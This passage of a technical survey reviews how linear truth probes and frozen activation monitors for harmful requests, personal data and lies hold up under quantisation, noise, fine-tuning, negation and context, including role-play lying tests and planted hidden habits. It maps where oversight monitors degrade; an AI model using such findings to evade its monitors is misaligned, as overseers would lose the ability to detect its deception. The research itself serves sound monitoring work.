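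| Noise | Model's average score | Score the probe predicted | AUC of the four probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.763–0.789 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.757–0.776 |
| 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.751–0.762 |

The probes ranked questions almost as well as before, even when the model's score had fallen by two-fifths. But their predictions became far too optimistic, which AUC does not measure. If a frozen truth probe behaved like this, it would still rank statements well but would need a new threshold.

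Liu and colleagues' noise results are for the transformers, so it is hard to know whether a linear probe would have held up as well. The linear probes they tried had an average AUC of only 0.58 on the clean model.

Much smaller noise occurs whenever a model runs, because computers round intermediate results. Changing how many inputs a model processes together (the batch size) changes the order of its additions, which shifts the activations by about 1% in a common 16-bit format. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 frozen probes for sentiment and spam, a third of them logistic regression, under different batch sizes and number formats. When the probes read the end of the prompt, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. The models' outputs were less stable, and rounding sometimes led a model to generate different text. Where that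 had happened by the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed. A truth probe that reads a fixed statement would avoid the problem of changing text.

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, used larger perturbations, including Gaussian noise in the hidden states. The average scores of ordinary hallucination probes rose and fell erratically as the perturbation grew. The paper's proposed probes became steadily less confident, but they receive the size of the perturbation as an input, and training penalises them if their confidence rises with it. The comparison also reports confidence rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how well either kind of probe still detected errors.

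### An experiment that would settle it

The missing comparison could use the same Llama model, statements and four methods as the pruning study by Fu and colleagues. For each quantised or pruned version, the experimenter would measure the error in every weight matrix and make several noisy copies of the original model by adding Gaussian noise of the same size to its weights. Several copies are needed because one draw of noise might be unusually harmful. If a method lost as much accuracy on the noisy copies as on the pruned model, the size of the error would explain the damage. If it lost much less on the noisy copies, the cause would be the pattern of deletion.

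The test should cover both refitted and frozen probes, and report AUC as well as accuracy and every random start for CCS.

Activation noise needs a separate test. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) uses a suitable procedure, adding noise to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. The experimenter should scale the noise to the typical size of the activations in each layer, because the same amount could be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another. A control that adds noise only to the vector the probe reads would separate the probe's own tolerance of noise from damage to the model's computation.

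The two kinds of noise might affect CCS differently. Both members of a contrast pair pass through the same noisy weights, so some of the error is common to the whole dataset and disappears when CCS subtracts the average activations. Fresh activation noise differs between the two members, which makes it harder for their probabilities to add up to 1. Repeating the test with the same activation noise in both members would show how much of any damage comes from this difference.

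## Does a probe still work after the model is fine-tuned?

Truth probes have mostly kept working on fine-tuned models, but probes for some other properties have often failed. Most of this evidence comes from frozen probes, whereas the pruning results all came from refitted ones.

### Truth probes on fine-tuned models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested mass-mean probes on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version given only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example dialogues, and the final Instruct model. They fitted each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth. These are the accuracies for the base and Instruct models.

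| Test topic | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct | Frozen minus refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | +1.3 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | +3.8 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | +3.5 |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | −2.3 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | −1.1 |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | −1.6 |

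The frozen probe was more accurate than the Instruct model's own probe on three topics and less accurate on the other three. On the SFT model, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points. The frozen probe's accuracy was at most 1.6 points lower on either model than on the base model, so these results show almost no sign of degradation.

The direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed far more, with a very low cosine similarity between the base and Instruct models. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. In contrast, the base model's truth direction steered the Instruct model's answers about as well as the Instruct model's own. One plausible reason is that the base model could already distinguish true statements from false ones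 but refused only 21% of harmful requests, so post-training had to create most of the refusal behaviour.

Du and colleagues probed the last token of a prompt that gave four worked examples and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". As with the lying prompts in the quantisation study, a probe at this position may partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

Ordinary post-training also doesn't aim to change which facts a model accepts. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested a harsher case, synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it treats their contents as real. For each of four hidden habits, such as self-promotion, they used about 40,000 documents that attributed the habit to an AI assistant from a fictional company. They trained a LoRA adapter either directly on the post-trained model or on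 the pretrained base model. In the second case, they then added the adapter to the post-trained model, which they call grafting.

The truth probes were logistic regressions, fitted on the unmodified post-trained model with 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. The table gives the AUC of the frozen probes, averaged over layers and the four habits.

| Model | Version | Statement alone | In chat format | In chat format, with the fictional assistant's system prompt |
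|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trained directly | 0.980 | 0.899 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Grafted | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained directly | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.944 |

The perfect scores in the first column match the probes' scores on their own training data, so the test probably reused those statements. It is therefore a better measure of how far the models drifted than of how well the probes would do on new facts. Direct training did more damage than grafting in every column. The worst of the four habits on Qwen3-14B, a tendency to give Anthropic safety researchers only positive feedback, lowered the AUC in chat format to 0.835. Starting every training document with a tag that was excluded from the training loss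 raised this to 0.968, so the damage from fine-tuning depends on the training recipe as well as the content.

The same probes also scored statements about whether real, fictional and made-up entities exist. On Qwen3-14B, their AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after grafting and to 0.65 after direct training. But the model's answers had changed too. After direct training, it gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. A probe that correctly detects what a model represents as true will score worse against the facts if the model now represents falsehoods as true.

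This explanation fits only partly. In the model's answers, the average probability that a made-up entity was real rose from about 6% to 60%. The probe's average for these entities rose only from 45% to 50%, while its average for real entities fell from 76% to 60%. Without a refitted probe for comparison, we can't tell from these results whether the model's beliefs changed or the truth direction drifted.

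### Frozen monitors for other properties

Duan's benchmark covers many more kinds of update, but none of its four monitors tests for truth. Three of them flag harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal data, respectively. The fourth, which Duan calls "refusal-compliance", flags unsafe requests in XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

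The probes are logistic regressions fitted on Gemma-2-2B or Qwen2.5-7B, both already instruction-tuned. Each probe reads the last token of a chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the old probes to the updated models. Duan completed 2,520 tests, each with a different combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
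|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation of the weights (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Only 1.9% of the 840 quantisation cells lost 0.05 or more, which is the clearest evidence that frozen probes survive quantisation, although the GPTQ, AWQ and 8-bit activation results come from Qwen alone. Merging a LoRA adapter instead of keeping it separate made almost no difference, and nearly the same cells failed either way. The damage therefore comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer serves the adapter.

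All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from just eight trained adapters, four for each model. Duan's confidence intervals for the fine-tuning rates treat these cells as independent, so they are too narrow. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA figure averages over adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy, whereas QLoRA was used only for safety. QLoRA's higher rate may therefore partly reflect the safety training rather than the quantised base model.

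The monitors differed greatly from one another. These figures cover all twelve updates, including quantisation.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Median change in recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
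| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

Quantisation accounts for only 16 of the 768 large falls in AUC, so the rates for fine-tuning alone must be higher than the overall rates. At least 82% of the fine-tuning cells for personal data lost 0.05 or more in AUC, compared with at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

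The recall columns show why a small change in AUC can matter to an overseer. The high-stakes monitor typically lost only 0.014 of AUC, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 points. Recall at this rate is noisy, however, because even the largest test sets have only about 150 negative examples.

### Refitting a probe or realigning the model

Duan refitted probes in 42 cells, and the median probe regained 98% of the lost AUC. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly moved the signal rather than weakening it.

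Refitting needs labels, so Duan also tried a repair that does without them. It starts by running the same unlabelled prompts through the original model and the updated one, which gives a pair of activations for each prompt, $a$ from the original and $a'$ from the update. The next step is to fit a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations back to the old ones, so that $Aa' \approx a$. The frozen probe then scores $Aa'$ instead of $a'$:

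$$s = \theta^\top A a' + b = (A^\top\theta)^\top a' + b.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe with the new direction $A^\top\theta$. If fine-tuning had only applied the same rotation to every activation, $A$ would reverse it, which is equivalent to rotating the probe to match the new model.

Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it restored at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This test is lenient, but the average results were much better than this minimum. The personal-data probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matching the activations to the wrong prompts, or using a random rotation as the map, made the probes worse, so the repair depended on correct pairing.

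The method should also work for a truth probe, including one fitted without labels. A potential weakness is that the map is fitted to reproduce the original model's activations, including whatever they encode about the truth of the alignment prompts. If fine-tuning had changed whether the model represents some of those prompts as true, the map would tend to undo that change as if it were drift.

Duan also trained a model to predict which monitors would fail, using only information available before the update was evaluated. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the actual losses, which is good enough to decide which monitors to retest first but not to replace retesting.

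### How a direction can rotate without hurting the probe

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found almost no loss after much heavier training. The experiment used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with two successors. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. The successors' vectors had the same number of dimensions as their base models' vectors, so the old probes could still be applied.

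Tsatsos used XSTest to train logistic regression probes for unsafe requests on each base model, and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors, but the frozen probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, which was not used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

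A rotation of 35° sounds large, but what matters is how much of the gap between the classes remains along the old probe's direction. Let $w$ be that direction, $\delta'$ the gap between the class centres in the successor, and $\Sigma'$ the covariance within each class. If the classes are bell-shaped with equal covariance, the frozen probe has

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\delta'}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma' w}}\right).$$

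The angle between the old gap and the new one does not appear in this formula. A two-dimensional example with $w = (1, 0)$ shows how little we can learn from that angle.

| Model | Gap between centres | Rotation of the gap | Spread along $w$ | AUC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | – | 1 | 0.92 |
| Successor whose gap has grown sideways | (2, 1.4) | 35° | 1 | 0.92 |
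| Successor whose gap has turned but kept its length | (1.64, 1.15) | 35° | 1 | 0.88 |
| Successor with more noise along $w$ | (2, 0) | 0° | 2 | 0.76 |

In the second row, the successor separates the classes along an additional direction, which the old probe doesn't use. The old probe performs as well as before, although a refitted probe would do better. In the last row, the gap hasn't rotated at all, but the old probe does much worse.

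The real successors seem to lie between the second and third rows. On XSTest, probes fitted on the successors had a higher AUC than the base models' own probes in all eight cases, by up to 0.052, so the classes had moved slightly further apart. If rotation alone caused the loss, a frozen probe on the distilled models would keep 82% to 86% of the separation that a refitted probe achieves, but it kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four model families, with wide uncertainty for each, and did not hold consistently for the instruction-tuned models.

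The same geometry could also produce the large losses in Duan's benchmark. If the clouds are round and the gap between them keeps the same length, an AUC of 0.90 would fall to 0.89 after a rotation of 17°, 0.85 after 35° and 0.74 after 60°. In the repair experiment, the AUC of the personal-data probes fell by 0.13 to 0.15 from about 0.855. Rotation alone would have to reach 56° to 59° to cause these losses, but less rotation could be enough with added noise.

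Tsatsos also constructed 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts under distillation. If fine-tuning moves many directions together, that would help explain why a single linear map per layer could repair all four of Duan's monitors.

The old alarm threshold became less reliable after distillation, even though AUC was stable. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

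### What could explain the disagreement?

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different monitors. Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, the most stable of the four, uses XSTest, which Tsatsos also used for training. On similar prompts and labels, the studies broadly agree that frozen probes usually still work after fine-tuning.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, give further evidence that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the concept being probed. They fitted probes for requests that seek private information inappropriately, then applied them to instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Accuracy fell at most layers but held up at several later ones. The privacy probe lost accuracy between Qwen2.5-14B and its Instruct version, whereas Tsatsos's safety probe gained 0.027 AUC across the same update. The comparison is imperfect because Das and Fioretto measured accuracy,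 which, unlike AUC, also falls when only the threshold is wrong.

Duan suggests that personal data may be fragile because it is a narrow, surface-level feature that occupies directions with little variance. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal data, which could contribute to the fragility. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the personal-data probes degraded by about the same amount under each of the three updates in the repair experiment, which included safety training. Truth is arguably a broad feature, like harmfulness, but breadth doesn't guarantee that a probe will survive fine-tuning, since Duan's harmful-request monitor lost at least 0.05 of AUC in at least half of the fine-tuning cells.

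The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Distillation on 800,000 examples is a much heavier intervention than a rank-16 adapter, yet it did less harm. The purpose of the training may matter more. In the repair experiment, the harmful-request monitor lost only 0.017 of AUC under privacy training and degraded mainly under safety training. But safety training left the refusal-compliance monitor mostly intact, so training on a related behaviour does not always break a probe. The starting model may matter too. Duan fine-tuned models that were already instruction-tuned, and Nutter and colleagues found that adapters trained on such a model disturbed truth probes more than adapters trained on its base model. None of these updates used a probe's score as a training target, a separate danger covered in a later section.

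The choice of layer is also a weak explanation for the difference between the two studies. Tsatsos transferred a simple difference-of-means probe at every layer of every model, and the worst loss was 0.030, while in Duan's benchmark LoRA caused losses at most of the layers tested.

Token position has better support. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of an unformatted prompt, whereas Duan used only the last token of a chat-formatted one. A chat prompt usually ends with formatting tokens, where an assistant prepares its reply, so post-training is more likely to change the activations there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also notes that chat formats differ in length, so counting back a fixed number of tokens lands on different kinds of token in different model families.

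Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the two token positions directly by transferring probes between base models and their post-trained versions in six families. The probes predicted whether a person or an AI had written a German text. At the text's own tokens, the average loss in $d'$, the distance between the classes in units of their spread, was at most 0.15. At the last token of the prompt, it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A drop in $d'$ from 2 to 1 would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76.

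Probes for the truth of statements also lost accuracy at the last token, with one exception. Laubrock did not store activations at the statements' own tokens, so the truth probes can't be compared across positions. The probes were also not strictly frozen, because Laubrock standardised each model's activations separately, which corrects for overall shifts that would have affected an unchanged probe.

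Two other results fit this explanation. Duan found a median loss of 0.082 for probes that read the model's response, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt, although this check covered only twelve cells. Nutter and colleagues' truth probes on Qwen3-14B lost 0.02 AUC after direct training when they read a statement alone, but 0.08 when the statement was in chat format. On Llama-3.3-70B, the format made little difference.

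Token position can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues also read the last token and found almost no loss. But they chose a layer with a strong truth signal, while Laubrock's losses grew towards the top of the network. The concept and the token position are the best-supported explanations so far, but these studies changed several things at once. Running Duan's four monitors on Tsatsos's models, at both token positions, would help separate the effects of concept and position.

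### No ranking of the four methods yet

No published study appears to have tested CCS or TTPD on a fine-tuned model, so the four methods cannot yet be ranked here. Even mass-mean and logistic regression are hard to compare, since Du and colleagues tested one and Nutter and colleagues the other, on different models and after different training. Tsatsos used both kinds of probe on the same models, but for unsafe requests rather than truth. With one fixed layer per family, logistic regression lost at most 0.019, and the difference-of-means probe never lost more than 0.030 at any layer. This gives no sign that either is much more fragile on that task.

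In frozen probes, the averages that CCS subtracts and the polarity direction that TTPD uses to set its threshold could also go out of date. An experimenter could re-estimate both without truth labels, using unlabelled pairs for the averages and polarity labels for the polarity direction.

Refitting poses a different risk for CCS, because fine-tuning can make a new feature prominent. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that training five models on wrong answers raised the AUC of refitted, labelled probes for separating honest from dishonest conditions by 0.16 to 0.28. Part of this gain may come from a signature of the fine-tuning rather than a stronger representation of honesty. If that signature took opposite values in the two members of a contrast pair, a refitted CCS probe could track it instead of truth.

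## Which methods survive negation, rewording and new context?

A probe can fail even on an unchanged model when it is applied to statements unlike those it was fitted on. Most tests on such statements don't refit the probe, so they resemble the frozen protocol. TTPD has scored best or close to best in these tests, but logistic regression matches it when the new statements have the same form as the training statements.

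### The trouble with "not"

Burns and colleagues presented CCS partly as a way to reduce sensitivity to wording. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was about 4 points more accurate than the models' own answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made the model give wrong answers.

Negation proved harder for probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on only affirmative statements to detect falsehoods. The network failed when Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, inserted "not" into such statements. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. They also tested CCS, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither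 probe generalised to negated statements, even when the training data included some.

Marks and Tegmark reached a more optimistic conclusion after fitting probes on one dataset and testing them on others that differed in topic and structure. A linear probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones, but a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and on new types of statement. CCS, logistic regression and mass-mean all transferred well between their datasets, and mass-mean did best.

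The two truth directions in TTPD explain this pattern. Bürger and colleagues tested each direction separately on held-out topics. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones, so it still separated true from false there, but with the labels reversed.

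Such a reversal is easy to miss with an unsupervised probe. *How well do truth probes generalise*, for example, uses labels to select the sign of each unsupervised probe. Selecting the sign again on every test set would make a fully reversed probe look perfect.

### New topics, compound sentences and role-play

In the July 2024 version of their paper, Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD, logistic regression and CCS on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs with different random samples.

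| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out topic, affirmative and negated | 93.9% ± 0.3 | 94.5% ± 0.7 | 82.3% ± 5.6 |
| Statements joined with "and" or "or" | 75.1% ± 0.4 | 70.2% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 3.6 |
| Lies told in role-play | 95% ± 2 | 79% ± 8 | 73% ± 12 |

Logistic regression and TTPD did about equally well on held-out topics. The training data included negated statements about the other topics, so the test measures whether a probe that has already seen negation can handle it in a new topic. The two methods also did about equally well on two more varied datasets, whose statements are sometimes ambiguous but similar in form to the training statements.

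This version of the paper doesn't include mass-mean, which was added in the conference version. In the study by Fu and colleagues, mass-mean matched logistic regression at 90% on held-out topics for Llama-3.1-8B before pruning.

All three methods did much worse on compound sentences. Bürger and colleagues built the "and" sentences from two statements on the same topic, each true with probability $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, so that both are true half the time. A probe that reported only whether the second statement was true would be 79% accurate, because it would be right about every true sentence (50% of the total) and every false sentence whose second statement is false (another 29%). The scores in the table average "and" with "or", so the comparison is rough, but an average of 75% is weak evidence that a probe responds to both statements.

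The threshold may be part of the problem. Bürger and colleagues found that adding compound sentences to the training data barely improved how well the direction separated true compound sentences from false ones. They also say that different types of statement need different thresholds. But the two truth directions do not contain all the information about truth. When they removed both from the activations, a direction fitted on affirmative and negated statements no longer generalised, but one also fitted on "and" sentences still worked on compound sentences. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar mixture of general and domain-specific truth directions.

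TTPD's largest lead was on role-play. In one of the 26 scenarios, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites. A buyer asks about bugs, and the model replies that it doesn't know of any. The termites exist only in the prompt, so facts learned in training don't determine whether the reply is true. A second version of each scenario removes the incentive to lie. The model produced four replies to each version, 208 in total. The first author sorted them by hand, and the test used the 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguous truthful replies.

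With 104 replies, the sampling error is about 2 points for TTPD and 4 for logistic regression, although replies to the same scenario aren't fully independent. The 16-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Logistic regression also varied widely between runs, so a probe two standard deviations above its average would match TTPD, while one two standard deviations below would score 63%. On held-out topics its scores varied by less than a point, so a high score there is a poor guide to how a particular logistic regression probe will do in role-play.

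The size of TTPD's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. Bürger and colleagues report 93.8% on role-play in their conference slides and 94% in the published abstract, but an abstract on the conference website gives 82%. The results also don't show why TTPD leads. It fits few numbers in its last stage, shifts its threshold with polarity, and in the July version also corrects for the length of the text, and any of these could contribute. Reporting AUC for all three methods would show how much of the lead comes from better thresholds.

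### Is a CCS probe consistent under negation?

Sadiekh and colleagues designed PA-CCS to test a CCS probe's consistency on pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe. In antagonistic pairs, the statements differ by a negation, as in "Immigrants all want to change our way of life" and "Not all immigrants want to change our way of life". In concurrent pairs, they are separate claims about the same subject, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

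The experimenter appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trains an ordinary CCS probe on the results. Each pair then has four probabilities. Let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and $\bar x^+$ and $\bar x^-$ the harmful statement followed by the same words. A consistent probe should give "Yes" to the safe statement about the same probability as "No" to the harmful one. Polar Consistency measures departures from this:

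$$PC = \tfrac12\Big[\big(p(x^+)-p(\bar x^-)\big)^2 + \big(p(x^-)-p(\bar x^+)\big)^2\Big]\cdot \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_1)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_2),$$

$$\Delta_1 = p(x^+)-p(\bar x^+), \qquad \Delta_2 = p(\bar x^-)-p(x^-).$$

$\Delta_1$ is positive if the "Yes" endings favour the safe statement, and $\Delta_2$ is positive if the "No" endings do. When they disagree, the score is negative. Despite its name, a good Polar Consistency score is close to zero, not high. The Contradiction Index measures whether the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

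$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar x^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar x^-).$$

The first three rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last follows from the formulas.

| Pattern | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | $p(\bar x^+)$ | $p(\bar x^-)$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear separation | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Contradiction | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
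| Complete uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Either measure can mislead when used alone. A completely uncertain probe has a Polar Consistency of zero, and the probe with no clear preference has a lower Contradiction Index than the one that separates the statements well. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore combine both measures with accuracy at telling safe statements from harmful ones.

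They applied the test at every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy reached 75% at 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% in the smaller models. Instruction-tuned versions tended to be more accurate and less contradictory than their base models. Even so, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41 among the larger models' layers with at least 75% accuracy. A perfectly symmetrical probe would have that index if it were far from confident, giving 0.71 to the correct endings and 0.29 to the wrong ones.

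As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt" but kept the labels, so "Not all immigrants" became "ttt all immigrants" and was still labelled safe. In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average, whereas switching between antagonistic and concurrent pairs changed them by 0.03 and 0.07. In every layer where accuracy had been at least 62.5%, replacing "not" with a random token lowered it, so the probes in those layers evidently depended on the negation.

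The control is imperfect because many antagonistic pairs differ by more than the word "not". For example, a probe could separate "Men should not show vulnerability" from "Men can show vulnerability and be respected" by the word "respected". That may be why a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on hate speech showed much the same pattern of separation with "ttt" as with "not".

The labels are the main limitation for truth probes, because a direction that tracks social approval or a pleasant tone could pass every part of this test. The concern is realistic, since the strongest contrasting direction that Schouten and Bloem found on COPA tracked pleasantness rather than the right answer. PA-CCS shows that an unsupervised probe can find a property that responds properly to negation, but it does not show that the property is truth. The same formulas would work on factual pairs such as "Bhopal is in India"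 and "Bhopal is not in India", and including true but unpleasant statements would help tell truth from approval.

### Does rewording weaken the signal itself?

Bürger and colleagues did not refit their probes when the statements changed. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) refitted theirs on the reworded statements, so a low score in their tests suggests that the signal has weakened rather than moved.

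They altered statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, negation, the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used the model's perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big),$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th of the statement's $N$ tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity correlated strongly with how rarely a statement's phrases appear in that data.

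On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original true/false statements, and AUC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise the fall as the slope of a fitted line, where a more negative slope means faster degradation.

| Probe | What it reads | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Activations | −0.43 |
| Three-layer neural network | Activations | −0.46 |
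| P(True) | The model's probabilities for "true" and "false" as answers | −0.64 |

The neural network probe degraded about as fast as the linear probe, so a curved boundary doesn't make a probe much more robust. The model's own answers degraded faster than either probe. Haller and colleagues did not test CCS, mass-mean or TTPD.

Negation was an exception, raising neither perplexity nor the error rate of the refitted neural network. The signal therefore survives negation in these models, and the earlier failures came from using a direction fitted only on affirmative statements. Translation lowered AUC markedly but hardly changed perplexity, so the model's familiarity with the text can't fully explain why probes degrade.

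The neural network's slope also varied greatly between models, from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested. Limited evidence suggested that larger models lose less under pruning, but they may lose more under rewording. Facts that the model didn't know do not fully explain the decline. When Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, AUC was higher throughout but fell at least as steeply.

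The slopes are best read as a ranking. Some exceed 1 in size, so they aren't correlations, and the same probe and model have a slope of −1.76 on MMLU in one analysis and −0.53 in another. The perturbations may also damage the statements themselves. Enough typing errors can make "Bhopal" unrecognizable, and machine translation can change a sentence's meaning. No representation of truth could survive such changes. Having people check the altered statements would distinguish these cases from fragile representations.

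### When the surrounding text changes

Unlike rewording, new context can change the correct answer. A probe's score for "The children are wet" should rise after a description of children playing in water but stay the same after a string of random characters.

Schouten and colleagues tested both kinds of response with CCS, mass-mean, logistic regression and a new variant of CCS, on Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. One dataset describes pictures that the model can't see, and the other contains school science questions. Each prompt states a premise, then a hypothesis that the probe scores. The change in the hypothesis's probability when the premise comes first is the premise effect:

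$$PE = p(\text{hypothesis after premise}) - p(\text{hypothesis alone}).$$

Their error scores divide unwanted changes in probability by this effect, $PE$. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.80 after the premise, so $PE$ is 0.30. If random characters in place of the premise raise the probability to 0.59, the unwanted change is 0.09, or 30% of the premise effect. Dividing by $PE$ lets us compare a probe that reacts strongly to everything with one that hardly reacts.

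The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant text often changed their scores too. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the model and the data. Schouten and colleagues also shifted the model's representation of a premise along a probe's direction and measured the effect on the hypothesis. The results suggest that the model uses these directions when it draws inferences from context, rather than only recording the outcome in them.

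When a prompt labels a premise "incorrect", it is unclear what a truth probe should measure. If the model accepts the label, the premise should no longer support the hypothesis, but if the model relies on what it learned in training, the label should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues score probes on both expectations and note that no probe can meet both. Someone building a monitor has to decide whether "true" means true in the world or true given the prompt. Researchers fit most truth probes on statements about cities, which do not distinguish the two meanings, but the role-play test requires truth given the prompt.

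*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how context changes the truth direction. For each statement, they took the difference between a model's activations just before a true completion and just before a false one, with and without context. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers, and the angle between them was much smaller in the middle layers. In later layers the angle levelled off or grew again. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than context that agreed with it.

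Context also tended to lengthen the difference, which should help a probe. The reported ratios are of squared lengths, however, so a typical value of 1.18, for Llama-3.1-8B on claims about disputed borders, means that the difference grew by about 9%. The angles probably overstate how much context would harm a frozen probe. Adarsh and colleagues computed an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles, so variation specific to individual statements increases the result. A mass-mean probe averages the activations first, which cancels much of that variation. The angle is smallest in the middle layers, where researchers usually place truth probes.

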